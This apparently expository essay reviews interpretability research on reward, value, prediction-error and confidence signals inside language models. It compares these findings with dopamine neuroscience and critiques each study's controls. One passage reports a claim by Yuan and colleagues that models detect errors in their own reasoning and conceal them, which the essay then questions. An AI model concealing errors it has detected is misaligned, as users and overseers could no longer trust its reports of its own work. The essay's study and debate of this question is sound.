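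On a single scale, a gamble that wins or loses 10 at even odds has the same average value as a safe option that always pays nothing, which is 0. With separate systems for reward and punishment, the gamble has an expected reward of 5 and an expected punishment of 5, while the safe option has 0 for both. Separate systems also distinguish a missing reward from a punishment. If an expected reward of 5 does not come, there is a prediction error of −5 in the reward system only, whereas an unexpected loss of 5 produces an error of +5 in the punishment system only. On a single scale, both errors are −5.

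Sands and colleagues scanned the brains of 47 people who were learning to make choices that won or lost money. A model with separate systems for gains and losses explained the choices better than a model with a single scale. The prediction errors from the separate systems also helped to predict how people said they felt about the outcomes, and matched changes in blood oxygen in several brain regions. Blood oxygen is an indirect measure of the activity of very many cells, so the scans cannot show whether different cells handle gains and losses.

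Dopamine recordings provide some support for separate reward and punishment systems. According to Schultz, unpleasant events such as air puffs excite only about 11 to 29% of dopamine cells in awake animals, and most of the others are unaffected or fire less. Air puffs also don't produce the two-way pattern typical of reward, in which a cell fires more when an outcome is better than expected and less when it is worse. If dopamine cells treated punishment as negative reward, more of them should show that pattern. Still, a cell that fires less after an air puff could be coding reward and punishment on a single scale. Showing that a second system exists requires finding the cells that predict punishment.

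### Predictions for an artificial network

A language model's activations can be negative, so the model doesn't have the low resting rate that limits how strongly neurons can signal bad surprises. If good and bad surprises affect the model differently, the difference must have another cause. If an experimenter finds parts of a network that respond to better and worse outcomes, measuring their reversal points could help distinguish the theories above, which predict different results.

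| Theory | A certain 5 becomes 0 or 10 at even odds | Those rewards become ten times larger | A missing reward compared with an equal, unexpected punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One average | Reversal points stay at 5 | All move to 50 | Same error |
| Distributional learning | They spread out, for example to 2, 5 and 8 | They move to 20, 50 and 80 | Same error |
| Normalised coding | They spread out, for example to 1.9, 5.0 and 6.7 | They move to about 2, 7 and 19, unless σ adapts | No prediction, since the formula covers only rewards |
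| Separate systems | Reversal points for reward stay at 5 | They move to 50 | Errors in different parts of the network |

A network could combine these schemes, for instance by learning separate distributions for rewards and punishments. Noise can look like a spread of reversal points, so the measured reversal points should agree between separate halves of the data and between different descriptions of the same stakes. Distributional learning also requires a positive correlation between asymmetry and reversal point. A language model's weights do not change during ordinary use, so an experimenter could not observe two learning rates in them the way Muller and colleagues did in monkeys. The experimenter would instead have to compare the slopes of the responses, or test how the model's predictions change as outcomes accumulate in its context.

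To have separate systems for good and bad outcomes, a model would need two directions whose scores can change independently, so that an option could score high on both. Removing one of them should then impair the model's response to rewards but not to punishments, or the reverse. Finding some units that respond to good outcomes and others that respond to bad ones would not be enough to show this, because both could reflect a single direction. If a direction scores +3 for a good outcome and −3 for a bad one, reversing its signs swaps the scores without adding a second measurement.

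## Do models predict reward and register surprise?

The work on dopamine cells suggests an experiment on language models. Researchers can give a model a task with rewards, calculate the values and prediction errors that a reinforcement learning program would compute at each point, and look for matching numbers in the model's activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) uses small games written as text. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) uses mostly mathematics problems, where a correct answer counts as the reward. Both papers report signals for value and prediction error.

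### A game in the prompt

Demircan and colleagues used Llama 3 70B, a Meta model trained only to predict text. The prompt described the model as an "optimal reinforcement learning agent" that should get as many points as possible. In each episode, the model picked left or right, which took it to an apple or an orange, then picked left or right again and received some points. The first choice never earned points, so playing well required learning which fruit led to more of them. Past episodes stayed in the prompt so the model could learn from them.

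The researchers ran the game 100 times. Each run had 30 episodes, and the moves in the first seven episodes were random. Llama 3 70B scored well above chance and often found the best route. The smaller Llama 3 8B did no better than chance.

To work out how the larger model was learning, the researchers fitted several simple learning programs to its choices. The best fit came from Q-learning, which stores a value Q for every action in every state and corrects it after each move:

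δ = r + γ × (highest Q in the new state) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) changes by α × δ

This is the prediction error from before, with action values in place of state values. Suppose the program rates going left at 5, and going left leads to the apple, where the best action is worth 9. With the researchers' settings, γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, the error is 0 + 0.99 × 9 − 5 = 3.91. The rating of going left rises from 5 to about 5.39, although the move earned no reward. A program with γ = 0, which ignores future rewards, would learn that both first moves are worth nothing.

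Q-learning fitted the model's choices better than the short-sighted program, with a negative log-likelihood of 2,729 against 2,864 (lower is better). A program that repeated its most frequent moves fitted worse than chance. The model therefore behaved as if it learned from future reward.

### Matching features to prediction errors

Each activation in Llama 3 70B has 8,192 numbers, and one number can help to represent many unrelated concepts. Demircan and colleagues therefore used sparse autoencoders, small networks that describe an activation as a combination of a few features. The autoencoder first converts the activation into a longer list of feature scores, in this case twice as long, and sets negative scores to zero. It then tries to rebuild the original activation from the scores that remain. Training minimises the sum of two terms:

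(error in the rebuilt activation)² + β × (total of the feature scores)²

The first term favours accuracy and the second favours descriptions that use few features. Only a few dozen features in a layer typically remained active after training, which made it much easier to search for a match.

The researchers trained an autoencoder for each of the model's 80 layers, using activations recorded just before the model chose. They included versions of the game in which the points or routes changed halfway through, which causes large prediction errors. They then compared every feature with the errors of the fitted Q-learning program.

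The feature that best matched the prediction error was in layer 34. The correlation was 0.58, so the prediction error accounts for about a third of the variation in that feature. The feature jumped when the model received unexpected points and when it arrived at an unexpected fruit. Arriving at a fruit earns no points, so the feature responds to more than rewards.

The correlation is probably slightly inflated, because it is the highest among the features in all 80 layers and because the researchers had some freedom in defining the errors. They averaged each error over the last four moves, and chose four partly because it fitted the activations well.

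The interventions are stronger evidence. When the researchers set the prediction-error feature to zero before each choice, the model earned fewer points and its choices looked less like Q-learning. Zeroing the feature least correlated with prediction error did not make the choices less like Q-learning, so passing activations through the autoencoder was not enough to cause that change. An equally active feature unrelated to prediction error would have been a better comparison, because the least correlated feature may hardly be active at all. Forcing the prediction-error feature to a negative value also made later features match both values and errors less closely. But the autoencoder never produces negative values for a feature, so this pushed the model into a state it would not normally reach.

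### Other players' points, and no points at all

In another experiment, Llama 3 70B read a Q-learning program's moves on a five-by-five grid and predicted its next moves. The program gained one point for reaching the goal and lost one for every other step. The model predicted the moves better when the prompt contained the true points than when it contained random ones, so it was using the rewards, not just memorising routes.

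Some features had correlations of at least 0.75 with the program's prediction errors. When the researchers removed four of them, from layer 40 onwards, the model predicted the moves much less accurately. Removing features with low correlations made very little difference.

The points in this experiment belonged to someone other than the model. Tracking what a player has come to expect helps a model predict the player's moves, and it can do this without treating the points as good for itself. The same explanation could apply to the fruit game. The prompt in that game addressed the model as "you", but the model might still have been predicting what a competent player in such a text would do.

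The third experiment used no points. The model read a 401-word sequence produced by a random walk through a network of 15 words, and had to predict each next word. Every word had four neighbours, so perfect knowledge of the network would give only 25% accuracy, and the model reached 24.3%.

With temporal-difference learning, a program can also learn how often it expects to visit each word in the near future, rather than how much reward it expects. It corrects this estimate, called a successor representation, after every step. Features in the model correlated more strongly with the successor representation (up to 0.62) than with a table of which word follows which (up to 0.49). Features also correlated much more strongly with the corresponding prediction errors than with plain surprise at the next word (0.60 against 0.18). Removing the best-matching error feature, in layer 64, cut accuracy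 from 24.3% to 18.9%.

A prediction error can concern anything a system predicts, so finding one in a model does not show that the model rates anything as better or worse. The random walk, for example, had no good or bad outcomes. The errors in the fruit game did concern reward, so an evaluation is more plausible there.

It is also unclear whether the three experiments found the same mechanism. Demircan and colleagues trained new autoencoders for each task, which they acknowledge are unsuitable for finding reward signals in arbitrary tasks. They studied only one model, so they recommend repeating the work on others.

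### Forecasting a correct answer

Xu and colleagues looked for a value signal in models doing more ordinary tasks. The models include versions of Qwen, Llama, Phi and Gemma, with up to 32 billion parameters. The reward is a correct answer, so the value of a problem is again the model's probability of solving it. The researchers had reason to expect this signal because a policy trained to earn reward implicitly defines a value function.

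Their value probe is a two-layer network. In the main experiments, its input is the activation at the end of the question, before the model starts its answer. The researchers use the rewards that the model's answers receive to train the probe to predict value. They then rank the activation's coordinates, the individual numbers that make it up, by the total size of the probe's weights on each one. They discard the lowest-ranked coordinates and check how well the probe still works.

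They measure this by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen problem the model solves higher than a randomly chosen one it fails. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The probe kept its predictive power when it used fewer than 1% of the coordinates, which Xu and colleagues call value neurons.

A value neuron is a coordinate of the residual stream. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 of these coordinates at each layer, so 1% is about 41. The name is a bit confusing because "neuron" in a language model usually means a unit inside a multilayer perceptron. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in that sense and found that those units are as sparse a set of features as those of sparse autoencoders. The latest version of the value-neuron paper, from November 2026, explains the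 difference and adds that the comparison with neuroscience does not establish a biological correspondence.

The forecasts are modestly accurate. Xu and colleagues compared their probe with several alternatives on four small models, using competition mathematics problems (MATH500) and multiple-choice science questions (ARC). The table gives the average AUC over the four models.

| Method | MATH500 | ARC | Both |
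|---|---|---|---|
| Value neurons | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Length of the question | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Linear probe on all coordinates | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Asking the model how confident it is | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Probability of the next token | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.48 |

The number of words in a mathematics problem predicted a model's accuracy nearly as well as the model's activations did. For the smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, word count was the better predictor on both benchmarks. The first version of the paper, from February 2026, did not make this comparison. It tested confidence on one model, where the value neurons had a rank correlation of 0.47 with accuracy and a linear probe on all coordinates had one of 0.46. Word count, added later, was the strongest competing predictor on average.

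Even the advantage of 0.05 over question length may be overstated. Xu and colleagues report the value neurons' score at the pruning level that gave the best result, and the other methods have no equivalent setting to adjust. If the researchers chose that level using the same problems as the final score, some of the advantage could be due to chance, because they picked the best of many measurements.

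A probe can also predict failure by detecting that a problem is hard for every model, without estimating this particular model's chances. Question length only partly captures difficulty. A more convincing test would use problems that one model solves and another fails, and check whether each model's activations predict its own results better than the other model's results.

The probe transfers to some extent. After training on MATH500 with Llama-3.1-8B, it reached an AUC of 0.692 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 0.661 for question length. It worked better at the end of a response, with an AUC mostly above 0.8 on another mathematics benchmark. This is less surprising, because by then the activations can reflect mistakes and signs of confusion in the finished solution.

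### Is value really concentrated in a few coordinates?

Xu and colleagues conclude that information about reward is concentrated in a small part of the residual stream. Good predictions from 1% of the coordinates do not quite establish this. If hundreds of coordinates carry overlapping information about difficulty, a probe trained on a well-chosen few will predict about as well as one trained on all of them. The smaller probe may even predict better, because it has less noise to fit. To show concentration, an experimenter would have to train a new probe on the other 99% and find that it predicts much worse.

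The selected coordinates are fairly consistent. Xu and colleagues compared Qwen-2.5-7B with two versions that other researchers had trained further by reinforcement learning. With 1% of coordinates kept, the original model's list shared about 44% of its entries with one version's list and 45% with the other's. Random lists would share about 1%. So a substantial part of each list was in place before that training, though more than half of the entries differed.

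Xu and colleagues tested the effect of setting these coordinates to zero. Zeroing 1% of the coordinates in a single layer reduced accuracy on MATH500 from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%. The model could still recall facts, so the intervention had not simply destroyed its ability to produce language. The researchers interpret these results as causal evidence that the coordinates encode information related to reward.

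The size of the effect is a reason for doubt, because a model that loses nearly all its mathematical ability has probably lost more than an estimate of success. A person who lost all sense of how well a calculation was going might give up too early or persist with a bad approach, but could still add and multiply.

One possible explanation is that the selected coordinates include some with unusually large values. Many language models have a few coordinates that are extreme on most inputs, and others that become enormous on particular tokens. Zeroing a coordinate that is normally very large can disrupt everything downstream, whatever information it carries. Such large values could also explain why the lists are stable, since a model's largest coordinates may well stay the same through further training.

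Xu and colleagues ran additional controls, but they still list large activations as a possible confound. Another is the probe's stability, since it might select different coordinates when trained on different samples of the model's answers. An earlier version of the paper listed neither limitation and concluded that the interventions "confirm" a specific link to reward. The limitations section of the November version says that the interventions offer "preliminary insights".

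The factual recall test is useful but not closely matched to the mathematics test, because recalling a fact takes a few tokens and solving a competition problem can take hundreds. If an intervention gave every token a 1% chance of an error that ruins the answer, a three-token answer would avoid such an error 97% of the time, but a 200-token solution would avoid one only about 13% of the time. General damage could therefore ruin mathematics and leave recall almost intact. A fairer comparison would be a long task that doesn't require judging progress, such as copying or reformatting a long passage.

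Zero is also an arbitrary replacement. Setting each coordinate to its average over many problems would remove the information about a particular problem and keep the coordinate at a normal size. An experimenter could also copy in the values from a problem that is much easier or harder for the model, as in activation patching. If the coordinates carry an estimate of success, the model should then act as though its chance of success had changed, for instance by checking its work less or more often, but still be able to do mathematics.

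Xu and colleagues thank Nell Watson for an independent, pre-registered replication (one whose plan was fixed in advance) and say it improved their understanding of the interventions. They don't report its results, so it can't yet count as evidence for or against their findings.

### Surprises in the middle of a solution

Xu and colleagues also looked for prediction errors. They couldn't measure the true value of a half-finished solution directly, so they had the model complete it repeatedly from the same point and used the fraction of completions that reached the right answer as an estimate. They estimated the prediction error for a step as the change in this fraction from before the step to after it.

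These estimates are noisy. With 16 completions at each point and a true success rate of one half, for example, the difference between two estimates would have a standard error of about 0.18 even if the step changed nothing. The researchers therefore kept only steps with an estimated error larger than 0.3 in either direction. In the earlier example of a failed problem, where the errors were +0.3, −0.6 and −0.1, only the contradiction (−0.6) would be kept.

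They trained another probe to predict these errors from activations, and call the coordinates it relies on dopamine neurons. In one example, the model starts a problem with little chance of success, and the activity of one coordinate rises sharply when the model derives a key result. The activity falls back as the rest of the solution proceeds as expected. In another example, the model starts with a high chance of success, and the coordinate's activity drops when the model makes a mistake.

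The examples look much like the recordings from monkeys, but the overall relationship is weak. For Qwen-2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo, a model trained by reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems, the average rank correlation across layers was 0.281 with a threshold of 0.3, which gave the highest correlation of the four thresholds the researchers tried. With a threshold of 0.1, which retains many more small and noisy errors, it was 0.152. A typical layer therefore provides only a rough guide to when something surprising has happened.

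Xu and colleagues also tested whether value neurons feed into dopamine neurons. In a 14-billion-parameter model, they zeroed the fifth of the coordinates in earlier layers that the value probe weighted most heavily. This moved the peaks and troughs in a later dopamine neuron's activity, while zeroing a random fifth changed its activity much less. We would expect this result if the model computed errors from values, but also if the value probe had selected the largest coordinates. The published example follows only one dopamine neuron.

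The error probe was more successful at guiding the model's writing. At each paragraph break, the researchers had the model write four continuations and kept the one with the best probe score. This raised average accuracy to 72.3%, compared with 67.3% for the best alternative. In an earlier version of the paper, Qwen-2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo scored 77.8% on MATH500 with the probe, 75.0% with a method that favoured steps reinforcement learning had made more likely, and 72.2% with random choice. A probe trained on MATH500 also raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 90.7% to 94.4%.

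The activations therefore contain information that can distinguish promising steps from unpromising ones. The experiment doesn't show whether the model uses that information when it works alone, because the researchers read the score and made the choice. The comparison also favours the probe, because it learned from steps labelled by repeated completions, while random choice and the method that achieved 75.0% had no access to those labels. Comparing the probe with a separate network trained on the same labels, but given only the text of each step, would show how much the activations add.

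The search can't show that the probe detects prediction error, either. All four continuations start from the same point, so they share an earlier value. If that value is 0.4 and the continuations lead to values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, the errors are −0.2, 0, +0.1 and +0.3. Subtracting the earlier value from each new one doesn't change their order, so the search would choose the same continuation with a perfect value probe as with a perfect error probe.

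The correlation with errors has a similar weakness. After a positive error of more than 0.3, the new value must be above 0.3, and after an equally large negative error, it must be below 0.7. The new value therefore tends to be high after large positive errors and low after large negative ones, so a probe that detected only the current value would also correlate with the errors.

An experimenter could separate a value signal from a prediction-error signal by comparing steps that reach the same value from different starting points. Suppose one step raises the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.7 and another raises it from 0.6 to 0.7. A value signal should be the same after both steps, while a prediction-error signal should be five times as large after the first. Similarly, a monkey's dopamine cells fire more for unexpected juice than for juice it expected.

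## Do models track whether their current attempt will succeed?

The value neurons of Xu and colleagues mostly predict success from the question, before the model has written anything. A value function should also change during an attempt, rising when the approach is working and falling when it is failing. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) found a direction in the activations of Qwen3-8B, a small open model that can write out its reasoning before it answers, that appears to track whether the current attempt is going well. Pushing the activations along this direction changed how likely the model was to stay with its approach.

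### Finding the axis with a guessing game

The researchers needed text in which the chance of success changes at a known point, so they had Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, write 300 conversations. In each one, a player rewrites Wikipedia paragraphs to satisfy a hidden criterion, such as including a dash or mentioning a musical instrument. The user replies to each attempt with +1 or −1, and the player gets up to five attempts per paragraph. At first the player guesses the criterion wrong. At a randomly chosen paragraph from the second to the sixth, the player discovers the criterion and from then on gets every paragraph right on the first attempt.

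Jiang and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on these conversations and recorded its activations on the first paragraph after the discovery. Suppose that the criterion is a dash, and that the player turns "I just ate a sandwich" into "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it". The words after the dash belong to a rewrite that has already met the criterion, and the words before it to one that has not. The value axis v at a given layer is the average difference between the two:

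v = (1/N) × Σ (h̄ₐ − h̄ᵦ)

N is the number of conversations, and Σ sums the differences across them. Within each conversation, h̄ₐ is the mean activation over the tokens after the one that satisfies the criterion, and h̄ᵦ is the mean over the tokens before it. To score a new passage, the researchers take the cosine similarity between v and the activation at each token, then average the results. Cosine similarity ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two lists of numbers match in pattern, regardless of how large the numbers are overall.

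The first test covered 25 criteria not used to build the axis. At layers 21 and 22, the axis distinguished tokens after the criterion from tokens before it with an AUC above 0.95. The axis therefore isn't specific to dashes or musical instruments. The main experiments use layer 21.

It is less clear that the axis represents value. By this paragraph, the player has already earned a point and has just stated the correct criterion in the reasoning before the rewrite, so anyone following the game would expect another point even before seeing the dash. If the chance of success rises from 0.9 to 1 at the dash, value has barely changed, but the requirement has gone from unmet to met. The axis could instead signal that the required part is done.

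Tokens after the criterion also come later in the paragraph, and models represent position. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard, 2025) trained linear probes to predict which tenth of a piece of reasoning a token came from. On Qwen3-4B, a smaller relative of the model with the value axis, the best probe was right 35.9% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A direction that only represented "later in the passage" could also do well on the held-out criteria, because that test splits paragraphs in the same way.

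The words that the axis promotes don't show whether it partly tracks position in the text. Jiang and colleagues multiplied the axis by the matrix that converts Qwen's final activations into token scores. They point to encouraging entries among the top 30, including Chinese phrases for "figure out a way", "go further" and "bonus points". But the list also contains "again", "next time", "also" and "when the time comes", which would suit a later part of a text just as well, and its top entry means "other issues". A more direct test would be to split the player's *failed* rewrites at matching positions. If scores on the axis rise there too, it partly tracks position.

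### Scores on mathematics and code

Position can't explain most of the results from outside the game. Jiang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B answer 455 questions from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition, and then asked, "Do you think your answer is correct?" They inserted "yes" or "no" as the model's reply, and "yes" scored higher. When they asked instead whether the answer was *incorrect*, "no" scored higher, so the axis does not simply detect agreement.

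The signal was present before the model replied. The researchers sampled 100 replies to each question and counted the model as confident if it said "yes" more often than "no". The average score over the last ten tokens before the reply separated confident cases from unconfident ones with an AUC above 0.75.

They then generated ten solutions to each question and looked for backtracking, which they identified by phrases such as "Wait" and "Let me recheck". The 1,584 solutions with at least one such phrase had lower scores than the other 2,966, even at the same distance from the start. This comparison doesn't rule out that hard problems might cause both low scores and backtracking. However, the score also dropped sharply within a solution just before the model backtracked. Difficulty can't explain this drop, because the problem stayed the same, and a signal that tracked only position in the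 solution would not have dropped there.

Both tests compare the axis with the model's own doubts rather than with whether its answers were right. The test on code comes closer to checking the axis against actual correctness. Jiang and colleagues took 225 correct solutions to problems from LeetCode, a website for programming practice, and damaged each one in several ways. They presented the correct and damaged versions to Qwen as its own work, and compared their average scores on the axis after the point of damage. The correct version tended to score higher for every kind of damage. The gap was largest for shuffled lines, at 1.05 standard deviations. It was 0.69 for variables renamed to single letters, and smaller for logical bugs and syntax errors.

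This order doesn't fit well with the idea that the axis estimates success. Renaming variables doesn't change what a program does, while a logical bug can make it fail, yet the axis separated the renamed programs more clearly than the buggy ones. Unreadable code is often wrong, so a rough estimate of success might rely on readability. Even so, the result suggests that the axis responds partly to how orderly a solution looks.

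### Raising and lowering the score

To test whether the direction affects behaviour, Jiang and colleagues steered the model along the value axis at layer 21, at every token.

| Test | Steering towards high value | Steering towards low value |
|---|---|---|
| Asked whether a partly written AIME solution will succeed | Says "yes" more often | Says "yes" less often |
| Solving AIME questions | Fewer solutions with backtracking | More solutions with backtracking |
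| Solving LeetCode problems | Shorter code, with fewer comments and type hints | Longer code, with rambling comments |

Reversing the first question reversed the effect, so the steering did not simply make the word "yes" more likely. Steering with the axes from several later layers had similar effects.

The change in backtracking is the most relevant to value, because a value function should help an agent decide whether to continue. Butlin's output condition for valenced experience also counts continuing or stopping an action as taking a stance on it. But the researchers measured backtracking by looking for phrases, and a direction for a confident writing style would also remove "Wait" and "Hmm" from the mathematics, strip the comments from the code and produce more claims of success. The evidence would be more persuasive if, when the model's first method was failing, low-value steering made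 it switch methods and high-value steering made it persist, whatever words it used.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from one model with 8 billion parameters. Jiang and colleagues built a second axis in a Llama-Nemotron model with 49 billion parameters. It distinguished tokens before new criteria from tokens after them with an AUC of about 0.8, which is well above chance but well below the result for Qwen. They used this axis to study how the model responds to being evaluated, and did not use it to repeat the tests of confidence and backtracking.

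### "This is going well" and "I want this"

If a language model represents confidence and desirability separately, then raising its confidence should not make it want something more.

Jiang and colleagues tested whether the value axis represents desirability, using prompts that ask the model to pick one item from a list such as "dolphin / broccoli / bolt cutter / accordion". They steered only the tokens of one item in the user's prompt and counted how often the model picked that item. The model picked it about 38% of the time with almost no steering, and less often under strong steering in either direction. If the axis represented desirability, steering toward higher value should have made the model pick the item more often.

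A second direction, the "boundary axis", did affect the choice. The researchers built it from the same games by comparing the paragraph in which the player discovers the criterion with the next one, which the player writes after receiving the first +1. Steering an item upwards along the boundary axis raised the rate at which the model picked it from 37.7% to 44.1%. The researchers suggest that this axis represents how good something is, meaning how likely it is to earn the user's approval, while the value axis represents the assistant's confidence in its own attempt.

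Training the model to prefer a word raised the word's score on the value axis in the assistant's reply but hardly changed it in the user's prompt. This makes sense if the axis reflects how well an attempt is going, because the assistant hasn't attempted anything while the user is still listing the options.

The evidence for two separate signals is only suggestive. The experiment covered ten words, the boundary axis moved the choice by only about six percentage points, and the two axes came from different layers. The researchers also built the value axis entirely from the assistant's text, so later layers may not use it in a user's prompt, whatever it represents. Still, a direction can change how confidently a model works without changing what it picks, so an experimenter who found only the value axis could not infer the model's preferences from it.

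### Predicting whether an answer will be right

Many other researchers have trained probes directly on whether a model's answers are correct. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used only the activation at the end of the question. They subtracted the mean activation over questions a model got wrong from the mean over those it got right, then used the resulting direction to score new questions. They tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

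The table gives the AUC for the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers trained its direction only on general trivia. For comparison, they trained a classifier on a text encoder's output and asked the model how confident it was.

| Questions | Correctness direction | Text encoder | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| General trivia | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
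| Birth years | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Olympic medals | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

On trivia, the text encoder beat the direction in the other five models. The direction did better than the encoder on new kinds of factual question, where the cues the encoder had learned from trivia no longer helped. This is good evidence that the activations contain information specific to the model's knowledge.

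The direction may reflect familiarity rather than a forecast of success. For one of the models, the correct answers with the highest scores included the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, and several models' "I don't know" replies had scores at the low end. Recognising a famous name helps predict success on a question about a birth year but is little help with a word problem. A general estimate of success should work on both, but on the word problems in GSM8K the direction was no better than chance for Llama 3.3 70B.

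Probes can do better once the model has begun to reason. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to detect wrong solutions to mathematics problems from the activation at the end of each solution. On new problems, the AUC ranged from 0.72 to 0.96 across five models. The models' own confidence ratings gave little indication of which solutions were wrong, averaging 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for correct ones.

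Problem difficulty could again explain the result, so the researchers compared correct and wrong solutions to the same problems. In Qwen2.5-7B, the average error score was 0.39 for wrong solutions and 0.15 for correct ones. In Qwen2.5-14B, the scores were much closer, at 0.50 and 0.45. Each comparison used only 13 to 24 problems, because it required problems that the model solved on some attempts and failed on others.

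Yuan and colleagues argue that models detect their own errors and conceal them. They found that a probe on the first step of reasoning had an AUC of 0.79, while a simple classifier based on the words in that step had 0.59. The difference may only mean that the classifier was too weak. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) tested a stronger one on Ouro-RLTT, a small model that runs its layers four times for every token. Kirin probed the first 48 tokens of the model's answers to logic questions, before it had stated any conclusion. When one answer to a question was correct and another was wrong, the probe gave the correct one a higher score 74% of the time. A language model trained to judge the same 48 tokens did about as well. If the text is enough to predict success, there is less reason to think that the model is concealing its errors.

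Both studies also tried to use these signals to improve answers, mostly without success. Yuan and colleagues steered against the error direction, which raised accuracy by at most 4 percentage points. Copying activations from correct solutions into wrong ones generally made accuracy worse, and one version reduced it to zero in the smaller model. They conclude that the signal is diagnostic and not causal.

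This conclusion is too broad, because a value signal could change a model's behavior without making it better at mathematics. Telling a student that a proof is going well won't correct the algebra, but it may stop the student from checking. Jiang and colleagues found effects of this kind on confidence and backtracking. Tests of whether a signal has a causal role should therefore measure persistence, checking and giving up as well as accuracy.

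### From confidence to value

Confidence affects at least one decision that models make, which is whether to answer a question or abstain. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave Google's Gemma 3 27B factual questions with four possible answers and a fifth option to abstain. They built a steering direction from questions on which the model was more confident and questions on which it was less confident. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and on 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence. A statistical analysis attributed about two thirds of the effect to shifts in confidence and about a quarter to changes in how the model acted on a given level of confidence. These results may overstate the role of confidence, because the researchers ranked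 questions by how much more probability the model gave to its best answer than to abstaining. The direction therefore partly encodes the choice between answering and abstaining that it was used to change.

A model can assess its answer without being asked to. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* that Gemma forms its confidence rating around the end of the answer, before the text that asks for a rating. Information about confidence collects at the line break after the answer, and the model retrieves it when it states a rating. Replacing the activation at that line break with one from a low-confidence question lowered the stated rating, even though the question and answer had not changed. The stored information also predicted the rating better than the answer's token probabilities alone. This meets one of Williams's thin requirements for valence,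 that a state should arise without anyone asking for a report.

When mistakes have a cost, confidence in a final answer is no longer the same as the value of giving it. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and abstaining earns nothing. If p is the chance of being right, then

value of answering = p − c × (1 − p)

Suppose a model has a probability p = 0.6 of answering correctly, and a correct answer earns 1 point. The expected value of answering is 0.6 points if mistakes carry no penalty and −0.6 if each one loses 3 points, but the model's confidence should be 0.6 in both cases. Varying the penalty therefore separates a confidence signal, which would stay the same, from a value signal, which would fall from positive to negative. None of the tests of the value axis on mathematics or code varied the penalty, so their results don't show whether the axis tracks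 value or confidence.

A model can also make sensible choices about when to answer without representing value. Answering is worthwhile when p, the probability of being correct, is above c / (1 + c), where c is the penalty for a mistake divided by the reward for a correct answer. The model therefore needs only a confidence signal and a suitable threshold, which is how Kumaran, Daw and colleagues describe abstention. They told OpenAI's GPT-4o that it was better to be safe than sorry, and it was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. It therefore behaved as if the penalty for a mistake were about 3.3 times the reward for a correct answer.

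Value also differs from confidence during an attempt. A half-finished solution may contain a sign error that the model will notice and correct four times out of five. The work so far is wrong, but the chance that the final answer will be correct could be 0.8. A model acting on its estimate of value would keep going, whereas low confidence in the current draft might lead it to start again.

In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in Qwen3-4B and in Qwen3-8B, the model with the value axis. They took wrong solutions to hard mathematics problems and, like Xu and colleagues, restarted the model many times from points along each one. For some solutions, restarts almost never reached the correct answer, even from the beginning. Others were recoverable from every point tested. The rest were recoverable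 until a particular step, after which restarting almost never helped.

The researchers then trained a confidence probe to predict whether each solution's final answer was correct. In Qwen3-8B, the probe's AUC was 0.81, compared with 0.77 for a classifier that used eleven features of the text, such as the number of sentences and how often the model checked its work. The probe rated 81% of the failures that a single step had ruined as more likely right than wrong, compared with 47% of the recoverable failures, even though the ruined solutions had worse prospects.

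A second probe, trained on how often the restarts succeeded, reversed this order using the same activations. A ruined solution had a 76% chance of scoring higher than a recoverable one with the confidence probe, but a 40% chance with the second probe. The probes' training also differed in other ways, so the change of target may not fully explain the reversal. Still, the activations contain information about a solution's chance of success that a probe trained only on final answers can miss.

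No individual probe found the step that ruined the solution more accurately than a rule that guessed a late step based only on the solution's length. A precise estimate of value would drop at that step, so the model could go back to just before it instead of starting over.

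## Do models represent which options they prefer?

The value axis and the correctness probes concern how well a single attempt is going. To study preferences between options, researchers record which of two options a model picks, use many such choices to calculate a numerical utility for each option, and look for a representation of those utilities in the model's activations.

### Turning choices into utilities

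Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied this method to 23 language models. They compiled 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer. The model had to answer "A" or "B".

Models sometimes answer the same question differently, so the researchers assumed that an outcome's utility varies from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at the time. The probability that it picks x over y is then

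P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

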